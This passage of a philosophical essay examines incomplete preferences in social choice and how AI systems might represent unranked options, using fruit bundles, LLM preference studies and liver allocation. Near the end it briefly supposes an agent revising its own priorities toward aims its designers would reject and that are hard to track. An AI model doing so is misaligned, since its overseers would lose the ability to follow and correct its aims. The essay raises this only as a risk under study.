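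The game gives Mira an average gain of one matchstick and one marble, and she would gladly take that gain for certain. But she prefers neither of the game's prizes to what she has, so by Negative Dominance she should not prefer the game. Denying that the average matters, on the grounds that she will never receive it, is not enough to avoid the conflict. The conflict also arises under the weaker assumption that Mira is neutral about risk when only one kind of object is at stake.

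The other assumption is the Independence axiom, which lets Mira replace part of a gamble with something equally good.

1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same is true of marbles.
2. By Independence, she is indifferent between what she has and a die roll with four equally likely prizes: (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Now replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Both changes are improvements, so she prefers the improved die roll to what she has.
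4. Two of its prizes, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in marbles, so an even chance of them is as good to her as (4, −2). Likewise, an even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) is as good as (−2, 4).
5. By Independence, the improved die roll is exactly as good to her as the Hard Game. She must therefore prefer the Hard Game to what she has, which violates Negative Dominance.

The case of the artists and bankers has the same structure. Lottery 2's total differs from the certain total of Lottery 1 by either (12, −8) or (−10, 10), for an average difference of (1, 1).

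*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) generalises the conflict to other incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of outcomes. The result requires gaps in which two options are both unranked against a third, but a point between them is ranked against it. Someone could avoid the conflict by denying that gaps have this shape, but given a mild continuity condition, a person who treats two goods symmetrically will have such gaps if she has any.

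This result affects the multi-utility approach to gambles, which has Independence as one of its axioms. Anyone who uses that approach for conflicting social aims has therefore usually given up Negative Dominance already, perhaps without noticing.

Lederman develops the alternative, a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance but weakens Independence, and he proves it consistent. Its drawback is that adding the same chance of the same third prize to two gambles can change how they compare. It also doesn't block the social argument, because Tarsney and colleagues derive their contradiction without using Independence.

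### Giving up Negative Dominance

Tarsney and colleagues think this is the most natural response for people who want to keep gaps. It suits those who read a gap as indeterminacy between complete rankings, because they can replace the principle with a weaker one, Supervaluational Negative Dominance. Under this weaker principle, one lottery is better than another only if every admissible completion ranks some outcome of the first above some outcome of the second, though the pair of outcomes may differ between completions.

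Lottery 2 meets this condition. On any completion that ranks the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, two well-paid artists are better than one artist and one banker. On any completion that ranks the banker's life higher, two bankers are better. So it is determinate that one of Lottery 2's outcomes is better than one artist and one banker, but indeterminate which one. Tarsney and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the weaker principle is compatible with their other assumptions when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

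This explanation is less helpful to someone who thinks the lives really have no ranking. On her view, none of the completions is correct, so their agreement that Lottery 2 has a better outcome doesn't make it true. She could instead argue that overall goodness only summarises how things go for each person, so comparing overall outcomes can leave out the fact that both people have better prospects under Lottery 2. That seems a good reply for social choices, but it can't explain why Mira should prefer the Hard Game, since nobody else is involved. To explain Mira's case, someone who believes in gaps would need something like Francis and Gustafsson's argument about reasons, on which gains in one respect can balance losses in the same respect across possible outcomes.

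As in Hare's puzzle, repeating the choice matters. Suppose a city faces the choice twice, with different people and independent coin flips, and the scores from the two choices are added together. Choosing Lottery 1 both times yields (20, 20), while choosing Lottery 2 both times has a 50% chance of yielding (22, 22). Negative Dominance rules out ranking Lottery 2 higher when the city considers one choice alone, but not when it considers the two together.

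Giving up Negative Dominance is mainly a problem for the view that an agent may defer to the attitude it would have if it knew all the facts. Schoenfield and Bales et al. accept a stronger, state-by-state version of the principle, so they can't give up the weaker one without changing their view. A designer who gives up Negative Dominance can keep a set of utility functions and let an AI system rank one gamble above another whenever every function gives it a higher average utility. The system would choose Lottery 2, and its overseers would have to accept that it sometimes ranks one gamble above another even though none of the first gamble's possible results is determinately better than any result of the second.

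### Giving up Personal Good

Some egalitarians already reject Personal Good. Suppose one lottery uses a coin toss to give two people either 1 each or 0 each. A second lottery uses a coin toss to decide which of them gets slightly more than 1 and which gets 0. Both people have better prospects under the second lottery, so it is better according to Personal Good. An egalitarian who cares about how people's lives actually compare may prefer the first, because it guarantees equality.

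This is a reason to reject Personal Good in general, but not to reject its verdict on the artists and bankers. Lottery 2 gives both people the same life whichever way the coin lands, so someone who wants equal outcomes has no complaint about it. Tarsney and colleagues likewise find no obvious link between egalitarian doubts and the wish to keep gaps in the social ordering. They report that Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, would give up Personal Good.

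People live only one of the lives they might have had, so a banker gains nothing from having had a chance of becoming a well-paid artist. This is another reason to consider Pareto judgements about outcomes more secure than those about prospects, and someone could accept the first and reject the second.

Personal Good also conflicts with Negative Dominance in some infinite cases, even when the ordering has no gaps. The following lottery continues without end, and a dash means the people don't exist.

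| | State 1 (chance 1/3) | State 2 (chance 2/9) | State 3 (chance 4/27) | Later states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Persons 2–3 | – | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Persons 4–7 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In each later state a new group, twice as large as the last, lives at −1. Anyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life, but total welfare is certain to be −1. Reversing every sign gives a second lottery, in which anyone who exists has a one-third chance of a good life and total welfare is certain to be +1. Personal Good favours the first lottery. A total utilitarian who accepts Negative Dominance can't agree, because −1 is never better than +1. At least one of the principles must therefore have exceptions. This weakens the argument for completeness, but it doesn't show which principle fails in ordinary finite cases.

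If a designer rejected Personal Good, the system would be permitted to choose Lottery 1 because neither lottery is better overall. That choice would give everyone affected worse prospects, with no better outcome for anyone else and no gain in equality to justify it. This is hard to defend in a system that acts on people's behalf.

### Accepting completeness

The remaining option is to accept both principles and conclude that the gaps don't exist. The obvious objection is that principles about lotteries should fit the facts about lives, because whether an artist's life is better than a banker's seems to be settled before anyone considers lotteries over lives. Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge this objection. It has some force, but we sometimes learn that judgements about simple cases are mistaken by seeing what they imply elsewhere.

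A complete ordering of outcomes could still leave lotteries unranked, for instance because reasonable people differ about risk. Tarsney and colleagues show that Personal Good closes many of these gaps too. Their proof also uses stochastic dominance, transitivity, and Substitution, the assumption that any sufficiently large set of possible people could make up an outcome exactly as good as a given one.

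1. Replace o₂ with an equally good outcome that contains none of the people in o₁. By stochastic dominance, the new lottery is exactly as good.
2. Move everyone from the second state into the first, leaving the second empty. Each person still has the same chances of the same lives, so by Personal Good the lottery is still exactly as good.
3. Do the same to any rival lottery. The two now differ only in the first state, so whichever has the better outcome there is the better lottery.

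The method works for any lottery with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. It is a weaker argument than the one about outcomes, because its second step turns a chance of two small populations into a chance of one large population or nobody, and anyone who cares about how lives are distributed within a state will object to that.

Similar principles can narrow the choice of ordering much further. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) gives an example with two states, which we can take to be equally likely. Ann lives at level 1 in the first state and doesn't exist in the second, whichever prospect we choose. Bob gets 1 in the first state and 7 in the second under prospect f, but 9 and 1 under prospect g. Bob is certain to exist and has better chances under g, and Ann's prospects are the same under both. Yet expected average welfare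 is 4 under f and 3 under g, so an average utilitarian would choose f. With further axioms, this kind of dominance reasoning leads to ranking prospects by their expected total welfare. Total utilitarianism implies the repugnant conclusion, so a designer who accepts completeness on these grounds may have to accept the repugnant conclusion too.

Infinite populations raise a problem for any complete ordering. Tarsney and colleagues cite results by William Zame and Luc Lauwers showing that, under fairly weak assumptions, a ranking of infinite outcomes must either be incomplete or have no finite description. No computer could store a ranking that has no finite description, so an AI system that had to compare infinite outcomes would need an incomplete ordering in practice, even if the true ordering were complete.

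In finite cases, the theorem doesn't determine which complete ordering a designer should use. If every pair of outcomes has a ranking, a critical range from 0 to 10 can only represent ignorance about the correct critical level. Choosing 5 because it lies in the middle would give the system a definite answer about every population without any evidence for those answers. A designer who accepts completeness could more reasonably have the system assign probabilities to several complete orderings, as Eckersley suggests. But the system would then need a way to compare the stakes across orderings, which the theorem doesn't provide.

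## Can an AI system tell that two options are unranked?

A designer who believes the social ordering has gaps needs a system that can recognise them and not mistake them for ties. Wang (2026) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current AI agents can't do this. He calls this inability the Identification Problem and treats it separately from the question of how an agent could come to prefer one of two unranked options.

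### Weighted sums and Pareto lists

Engineers who want a system to pursue several objectives usually use one of two methods. The first, scalarisation, gives each objective a fixed weight and adds the weighted scores into a single number for the system to maximise. Planning software for self-driving cars, for example, continually scores the possible paths for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the path with the best weighted total. Engineers set the weights by trying them out in test scenarios. Wang notes that nobody claims these weights express a defensible moral judgement about how to distribute risk.

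Pareto optimisation uses no weights. It discards any option if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and lists the rest. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. Sharing livers across wider areas reduces regional differences in access, but it also lengthens transport and puts the organs at greater risk. The researchers identified the policies that could not improve on one objective without getting worse on another, and left the choice among those to policymakers.

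Wang uses bundles of fruit to show that both methods miss the difference between indifference and a preferential gap. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges. She might be indifferent, meaning that she values them exactly equally. Another shopper might have a preferential gap, so she would still prefer neither bundle if someone added a slice of orange to the one with 3 apples.

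Suppose a system scores the bundles by counting each apple as 1.5 oranges. Both bundles score 8.5, so the system treats them as equally good. If a slice of orange is added to either bundle, the system ranks that bundle higher. The indifferent shopper would do the same, but the shopper with the gap would still not rank one above the other. Changing the weight wouldn't help, because any weighted sum gives each bundle a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

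A Pareto list includes both bundles, since one has more apples and the other has more oranges, and it still includes both after someone adds the slice. This suits the shopper with the gap, but the indifferent shopper gets the same list. The list also keeps options that are plainly worse overall. A bundle of 4 apples and no oranges stays on it because it has the most apples, though few people would choose it over 3 apples and 4 oranges. In Wang's more extreme example, an algorithm that counts cake among its objectives would list both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, even though nobody finds that choice hard.

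Wang accepts that engineers use Pareto optimisation only to narrow the set of options. He objects that no later step in the usual process separates unranked options from equally good ones. He overstates his case when he says that agents designed as optimisers cannot find any options incommensurable. A program that stores several utility functions can check whether they rank the options the same way, and his own remedy works like this.

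### What goes wrong when a system misses a gap

Wang's most serious worry is what he calls the blockage problem. Suppose every expert agrees, with complete confidence, that efficiency and fairness both matter and that no exact weighting of the two is correct. A system that uses any fixed weights, such as 50:50, then contradicts the experts. More research or a better voting procedure would not help, because the experts have no doubts or disagreements to resolve. Pure utilitarians would escape the problem because they think there is a correct formula, as would anyone persuaded by the dominance arguments for completeness.

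Wang's untrustworthiness problem starts with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. If the student had found this choice easy, we would think something was wrong with him. Wang expects people to be similarly suspicious of an AI system that never finds a choice hard. This argument is weaker, because a system could label the right choices as hard and still choose badly. Wang also concedes that people have long let ordinary software make decisions for them without requiring it to recognise hard choices. He thinks the issue matters more for AI agents because they do more kinds of work with less supervision.

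The unreliability problem arises when a system learns from people's choices, which don't always reveal a preference. If Wang books a holiday in Lisbon instead of Barcelona, he may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or thought about the choice until he came to prefer it. A system that learns from bookings can't tell which of these happened.

An agent's hesitation doesn't reliably show that two options are unranked. One measure of hesitation is policy entropy, which is higher when an agent spreads its probabilities more evenly over the available actions. For two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 at 50/50 and about 0.47 at 10/90. Wang points out that an agent's probabilities may be even because the options are unranked, because they are equally good, or because the agent doesn't know which is better. Low entropy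 doesn't reliably show a preference either, since an agent may always take whichever of two unranked options comes first.

### Reward models that must agree

Wang's remedy borrows from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury in which each member holds one permissible ranking. Wang would similarly give the agent an ensemble of reward models. Each model adds up the same objectives using a different permissible set of weights, and the agent has a preference only when all the models rank the options the same way.

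Suppose three models count an apple as worth 1, 1.5 and 2 oranges.

| Bundle | Apple worth 1 | Apple worth 1.5 | Apple worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 apples, 4 oranges | 7 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 3 apples, 4½ oranges | 7.5 | 9 | 10.5 |
| 5 apples, 4 oranges | 9 | 11.5 | 14 |
| 1 apple, 7 oranges | 8 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 4 apples, no oranges | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The three models rank Wang's two bundles differently, so the agent reports a gap. Adding half an orange to the bundle with 3 apples doesn't make the rankings agree, but adding two apples does, because all three models then rank that bundle higher. All three rank 4 apples alone below both of the original bundles, so the agent can discard an option that was still on the Pareto list.

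This is a multi-utility representation, and it works like Sen's range of exchange rates. With two objectives, only the most extreme weights matter, because the difference between two bundles' scores changes linearly with the value of an apple. If the models at both extremes rank the bundles the same way, so does every model between them.

The models in an ensemble rarely all rate two options as equally good. Wang's models rate identical options as equal, but with two objectives and a varying exchange rate, they cannot all rate any other pair as equal. A shopper might be indifferent between red and green apples but have no ranking between apples and oranges. To represent her, the models would have to use the same value for one exchange rate and different values for the other. With more than two options, the result also depends on what the models output. If each model outputs only its top-ranked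 option, the ensemble follows E-admissibility. If the agent discards only the options that every model ranks below the same rival, it follows maximality.

Choosing the weights is a harder problem. The ensemble can identify unranked options only after somebody has decided which weights are permissible. If that person let an apple be worth anything from a tenth of an orange to ten oranges, the agent would find almost every pair of options unranked. Developers could instead train several models on the same choice data, but those models might disagree only because there was too little data. Wang contrasts his ensemble, which assumes that no single set of weights is correct, with robust optimisation, which guards against not knowing the correct set. The two methods can involve very similar calculations, so a designer who wants to conclude that options are unranked needs a separate argument that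 the range of weights doesn't just reflect ignorance. Wang presents the proposal as a conceptual exploration and did not test it. He expects an ensemble to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

### What forced comparisons leave out

Designers who don't want to choose the weights themselves can try to learn them from people's choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that the standard methods assume complete preferences. These methods usually treat a person as a noisy maximiser who chooses option c with probability proportional to exp(βu(c)), where u(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The odds between two options then depend only on the difference in their utilities, so an even split always means equal utilities.

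This assumption distorts the data when the ordering has a gap. Suppose people split evenly between the clinics (A) and the preschools (B), and also between the clinics with an extra nurse (A+) and the preschools, but choose A+ over A 95% of the time. We would expect answers like these if A and B were unranked. No utility function fits them, because the two even splits require all three options to have the same utility, and people would then choose A+ over A only half the time. If each pair has the same number of answers, the best-fitting function puts B midway between A+ and A, and predicts that people will choose A+ over B 66% of the time and B over A equally often. The learner has then ranked options that are unranked, and the poor fit looks like noise.

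Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend other ways to represent preferences, such as rewards with several components or utilities given as intervals, which can leave options unranked. They also propose modelling human decisions in three steps, in which people evaluate the options by separate standards, weigh those standards against each other where they can, and then decide. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may get stuck at the second step. A system can use these representations to record that two options are unranked, but it still needs data showing that they are.

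In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study what a learner could gain from letting people give other answers. In their model, a person has several weighted priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting her family. The model adds up the evidence for each option separately, giving totals s⁺ and s⁻, and compares them with two thresholds, τᵣ and τₖ.

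- The person is indifferent if s⁺ + s⁻ is below τᵣ.
- She is conflicted if s⁺ + s⁻ is at least τᵣ, but the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ is less than τₖ(s⁺ + s⁻).
- Otherwise she prefers the option with more evidence.

Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich is indifferent, but she may be conflicted if the choice is between her mother and 1,000 strangers.

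Suppose both thresholds are 0.25. If a person's evidence for two programmes is 0.40 and 0.35, the difference is 0.05, below the 0.19 that a preference would require, so she is conflicted. If the evidence is 0.05 and 0, the total is too low and she is indifferent. The standard forced-choice model uses only the difference, which is 0.05 in both cases, so at the noise level in Flanigan and Si's simulations it predicts the same 62% chance that she will pick the favoured option.

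However, indifference in this model isn't the same as equality. If a small improvement raised the evidence from 0.05 to 0.07, the person would still be indifferent. Small improvements also leave her without a preference when she is conflicted. The model is therefore useful for separating hard choices from trivial ones, but it doesn't separate unranked options from equally good ones.

Flanigan and Si simulated a learner that estimates the weights a person gives to five features of candidates for some benefit. They drew 40 sets of weights at random. When the simulated people were indifferent or conflicted, they tossed a coin, followed their most important decisive priority, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learner treated these as ordinary answers, and its estimates of the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions lost only 0.5%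 to 2.6% of the value at stake on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst cases.

Allowing people to report indecision made learning much faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports had a weight error of 0.014 after 100 questions, out of a maximum of 2. The error was 0.16 for a learner that received only forced answers, even though the simulated people answered exactly as it assumed, and 0.34 for a learner that discarded the questions people couldn't answer. Distinguishing conflict from indifference had almost no effect, so a single "can't decide" button would have worked about as well. Forced answers did better only when indecision was most widespread.

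These results depend on people reporting indecision accurately, and Flanigan and Si warn that real people might press the button to avoid the effort of deciding. The simulations measure how well the learner recovers one exact set of weights, so they show that indecision helps it find those weights, but not that a system should leave some options unranked once it has found them. Flanigan and Si argue separately that it should, on the ground that a choice made under conflict carries less authority than a decisive one.

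Comparing single cases can also miss some priorities entirely. Someone who wants a rule to avoid placing most of its harms on one group can't say whom it should spare in one case without knowing what it does in the others. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of these comparisons can reveal the most extreme priorities of this kind.

Flanigan and Si cite experiments on allocating kidneys in which participants who could say they were undecided often did so. Wang doubts that surveys could go further and ask people whether options are incommensurable or equally good, because few people have the concept of incommensurability, and a small group of trained experts would not be representative. Surveys could avoid this difficulty by using a series of small-improvement questions, in which respondents would only have to say whether each improvement changed their answer. Their answers could rule out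 equality, but not ignorance or vagueness.

### What language models' own choices show

Researchers have also measured how complete language models' own preferences are. These studies concern what a model would choose, so even a clear result wouldn't show whether a social ordering ranks the options. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and required them to answer only "A" or "B". It asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted utilities to the answers. Larger models chose more decisively, and their fitted utilities predicted new choices better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes contained a cycle. The paper interprets the growing decisiveness as a form of emerging completeness.

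When a model has to pick something, its decisiveness is poor evidence that its ordering is complete. An agent that leaves many pairs of options unranked might still choose the same way every time it faces a given pair, and if its choices all followed one complete ordering consistent with its partial one, they would contain no cycles. The fitted utilities can't represent these gaps properly either, because they treat each outcome's utility as an independent draw from a bell curve. Giving B a very wide curve would let it be chosen about half the time against both A and A+, while A+ reliably beats A. But B would then also be chosen about half the time against a slightly improved version of itself, which an agent with gaps could still reliably prefer.

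When they had no stable choice between two outcomes, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues count this as 50–50 indifference, which they show makes the utilities predict other choices better. The habit can reasonably be read as a lack of preference, but the better predictions don't show that it is indifference, because the alternative they tested was to take the answers at face value, not to leave the two outcomes unranked.

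Offering a neutral answer can change how a model appears to rank options. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that such a ranking of lives by country did not reappear when a model could say it was indifferent. In their separate survey experiments on five models, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words often shifted the responses by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

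Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. These neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers. The researchers also ranked the values by what the models chose in concrete dilemmas. The two rankings usually matched better when a model could be neutral about the abstract values but had to choose in the dilemmas than when it had to choose in both. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could be neutral in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because they gave too few decisive answers to produce a stable ranking.

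Forcing models to choose therefore produces many apparent preferences that disappear when another answer is allowed. But an agent with complete preferences over fully described outcomes could also answer "Depends", because whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the case. Giving that answer is therefore not the same as reporting that two options are unranked.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran the study closest to a small-improvement test. They built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, in which each step strengthens the feature that makes the statement worth choosing. They then had models compare every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, and always required a choice. They argue that a coherent model should never choose a better step less often than a worse one against the same fixed statement. The share of comparisons that met this standard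 ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, which has had only initial training, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's share from 41.3% to 58.6%. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. But when models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

Ajayi and colleagues treat the failures as incoherence, but some could be gaps in the models' rankings. Suppose a model picks A over B and A+ over A, but then picks B over A+. If B is unranked against both A and A+, maximality permits all three picks. Ajayi and colleagues observe that the models usually stuck to one answer instead of splitting evenly. However, they ran the models at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. Choosing the same statement in both orders is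 better evidence of a preference, though a fixed habit of filling gaps could also produce that result. Some failures may also be noise, since one small dip anywhere on the ladder is enough to fail. The failures were most common for religion and personal freedom, where people disagree deeply. We would expect this if the models had gaps there, but also if they had absorbed contradictory opinions.

Two other studies question whether fitted utilities describe anything that guides a model's behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports blind quality comparisons of 8,400 pairs of work samples. In each pair, one sample was linked to an outcome with high fitted utility and the other to an outcome with low fitted utility. The utilities differed substantially, yet the models did no better work for the high-utility outcomes. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*,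 Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay for one. They found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. Gaps in a model's preference ordering could cause such inconsistencies, but so could noise or sensitivity to wording, and a numerical answer does not show which is the cause.

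A better experiment would add the answer "neither" to Ajayi and colleagues' ladders. A model with a gap should answer "neither" when it compares several neighbouring steps with an outside statement, but still rank those steps against one another. An indifferent model should give that answer at one step at most. A wide band of "neither" answers would be less likely to be noise if the model could reliably tell neighbouring steps apart. The model might still answer "neither" because it lacked information, so researchers would also need to check whether the band narrowed when they described the outcomes more fully.

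## What should an AI agent do when several permissible options remain?

Maximality rules out some options but often leaves more than one, so the agent needs another way to choose. It could pick at random, keep whatever is already in place, play safe, think for longer or ask somebody. Which policy it follows matters more when thousands of copies of the same software face similar choices than when one person makes a single choice, because a habit that is harmless in one agent can then determine how a whole public service works.

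### The liver-allocation frontier

Somebody has to decide how far a donated liver may travel to reach a sicker patient. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, ran the study behind Wang's example of Pareto optimisation. They simulated seven families of allocation rules on American waiting lists and organ arrivals from 2010 and 2011, and averaged 20 runs for each rule. One family offers livers to the most critical nearby cases first, then ranks everyone else in the country by

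score = urgency − λ × distance,

where urgency is a medical measure of how sick the patient is, and distance runs from the donor hospital to the patient's transplant centre. The number λ is an exchange rate between the two. Suppose one patient has an urgency of 35 and is 400 nautical miles away, while another has an urgency of 28 and is 50 miles away. If λ is 0.01, they score 31 and 27.5, so the sicker patient comes first. If λ is 0.03, they score 23 and 26.5, so the nearer patient does. Setting λ to zero ignores distance altogether.

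In Wang's account, the hard choice is between the undominated rules, some of which save more lives while others give regions more equal access. Policymakers make that choice when they fix λ. The software then ranks the candidates for every liver, which involves no further hard choices.

The scores below are illustrative. Suppose the agent accepts any weight on survival from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest on equal access.

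| Rule | Survival | Equal access | Total at weight 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| National | 2 | 9 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

Each rule is best at some admissible weight, so both maximality and E-admissibility permit all three.

### Picking at random

Random choice is fast and uses few resources, and Wang adds that it may be fairer. It is appropriate only if the agent has already excluded every worse option and nothing else favours one of those left. Wang thinks it suits a choice between holidays, but not a choice as serious as the one Sartre's student faced.

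The lottery can also be worse than one of the rules it picks from. Giving each rule an equal chance yields an average of about 5.7 on both scales, while the middle rule guarantees 6 on both. If the agent ranks gambles by their averages on every utility function, the middle rule is better than the lottery, even though it is not better than either of the other two rules. An agent should therefore compare the lottery with the other options before using it.

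Suppose that thousands of copies each handle some of the country's livers, and each draws its own rule. If the effects add up, the overall result will be close to the lottery's average. The service will almost certainly do worse on both survival and equal access than if every copy had used the middle rule, even though every copy chose a permissible option. Patients with the same illness at the same distance will also get different treatment, depending on which copy handles the liver. A single draw shared by all the copies would avoid this inconsistency, but it would leave a national policy to chance.

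Wang notes that randomising breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice, which partly releases the agent from accountability. The people who decided that the agent should randomise are still accountable.

### Keeping the rule in force

The economist Truman Bewley proposed that people who cannot settle on exact probabilities keep the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability they accept. The same idea works for weights. If the local rule is in force, the agent keeps it, because the middle and national rules both score lower when survival has a weight of 0.7. It would switch to a rule that scored 9.5 and 2.5. But if the national rule were in force, the agent would keep that one, so two countries with the same values could run opposite systems indefinitely.

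Keeping the status quo assumes that an option has some claim because it is already in force. Often it does, since change is disruptive and people have made plans around the existing rule. The policy also stops an agent from switching back and forth between unranked options. It is hard to defend when the existing rule is an accident of history or has obvious faults. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* describes a change to American liver allocation in February 2020. Until then, the transplant network allocated livers within 11 regions, and patients in some regions were much sicker than in others by the time they received one. The network replaced the regions with circles around each donor hospital. Critics objected that a circle of 150 nautical miles around Philadelphia takes in the entire mid-Atlantic region, while the same circle around Salt Lake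 City covers mostly sparsely populated land. An agent that kept the status quo could have retained the regions in January and the circles in March without changing its view of which outcomes are better.

Copies that share a baseline will act alike and predictably. If each copy instead treats its own last action as the status quo, an arbitrary first choice can become permanent, and copies can end up following different rules.

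### Playing safe across the weightings

A cautious agent might choose the option with the highest worst score across the admissible weights. Here that is the middle rule, which never scores below 6, while the other two can fall to 4.1.

The usual reason for caution, as in robust optimisation, is that the agent might be wrong about the weights. If no weighting is correct, the agent cannot make this error. A designer could still argue that the middle rule is easier to justify to people who weigh the two aims differently, but that argument is about fairness between points of view.

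The agent's choice under this rule also depends on where each scale starts. Suppose we add 5 to every survival score, as we might with a different baseline. The differences between the options' scores stay the same, and so does the social ordering. But the worst scores are now 5.6 for the local rule, 7.5 for the middle rule and 7.6 for the national rule, so the agent switches to the national rule.

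The agent can avoid this by minimising the largest regret, which is the most that an option falls short of the best one at any weight. The middle rule's largest regret is 0.9 and the others' is 2.8, wherever the scales start. But regret depends on which options are available. Adding a very local rule that scores 13 for survival and 0 for equal access changes the largest regrets to 2.8 for the local rule, 3.0 for the new rule, 3.1 for the middle rule and 5.0 for the national rule. The agent then switches from the middle rule to the local one because of an option it doesn't choose.

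An agent can also be cautious by observing fixed limits. *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (Lin, 2025) proposes maximising the expected benefit of transplants within two limits. The system must be confident enough in a predicted difference before acting on it, and it may not pass over a patient at high risk of dying soon for a marginal or uncertain gain. Officials can explain such limits to patients more easily than a worst case over weightings, but someone still has to set them.

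Every copy of a cautious agent will choose the same rule if the copies use the same scales and menu. The copies then treat similar cases alike, but a badly chosen scale affects every patient in the same direction.

### Thinking for longer

Further deliberation makes most sense when the comparison is unfinished, and it may also turn up a better option. In simulations of the 11-district policy then in force, Bertsimas and colleagues replaced the standard measure of urgency with a machine-learning prediction of which patients would die or become too ill for a transplant. This reduced deaths by an average of 418 a year. If access stays as equal as before, this is an improvement regardless of how survival is weighed against access. More simulations of the same rules would make the estimate of deaths more precise but wouldn't show how many deaths a gain in equal access is worth.

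Deliberating longer is a poor choice when the delay would do more harm than good. A donated liver, for example, won't last the year that a committee can spend studying λ. If thousands of copies of an agent each reconsidered λ, they would also duplicate work and might reach different answers, so it would be better to run a single inquiry and share its results.

Wang and Chang both think that a person who finds two options unranked can come to prefer one by reflecting, without learning any new facts. Wang calls this resolving a hard choice, as opposed to picking. He argues that current AI agents can't do it, and he calls this the Resolution Problem. If an agent's objectives leave two options unranked, they give it no further basis for choosing. The agent can choose at random or replace its ensemble of reward models with a single weighting, but either way it is only picking. To resolve the choice,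 it would have to change its objectives, as people do when they reconsider their priorities.

According to Wang, no known technology lets an AI agent do this the way people do. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but they follow higher-level procedures that people designed for human purposes. Wang relies on expert opinion for this claim and doesn't try to prove it. The contrast is also less clear than he suggests, since upbringing and culture shape how people revise their aims. Wang replies that people don't usually revise their aims to serve a higher authority. But it isn't obvious why whom the revision serves should determine whether the agent has really formed a preference.

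Even if agents could resolve hard choices, Wang is unsure that we should let them. The main reason to let them is that sometimes there is no time to consult anyone and a random pick would be inappropriate. Resolving hard choices might also matter if we ever held AI agents accountable for their choices, though Wang admits that most philosophers seem sceptical about that. But an agent that can revise its own priorities may come to pursue aims that its designers would reject, and its objectives become harder to track. Limiting these revisions would reduce the danger, but Wang thinks the limits may be difficult to set. People may also want to make some value trade-offs themselves. Wang offers these considerations as a framework and gives no verdict.

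The case for letting an agent settle a choice by changing its own priorities seems weak when it acts on other people's behalf. When Sartre's student commits himself to the war, he reshapes his own life. If an allocation agent came to care more about survival, it would change the treatment of patients who had no part in its deliberation. If its copies deliberated separately, they might end up with different priorities. If they shared one result, a single change in the agent's priorities would become national policy.

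### Referring the choice to people

Chang would involve people when several permissible options remain. In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), which Wang discusses, Chang argues that AI design makes no room for hard choices, even where it allows for uncertainty and incompleteness. On her theory of choice, people should make these choices because, when the reasons supplied by the facts don't settle the matter, a person can commit to one option and thereby give herself a new reason to choose it.

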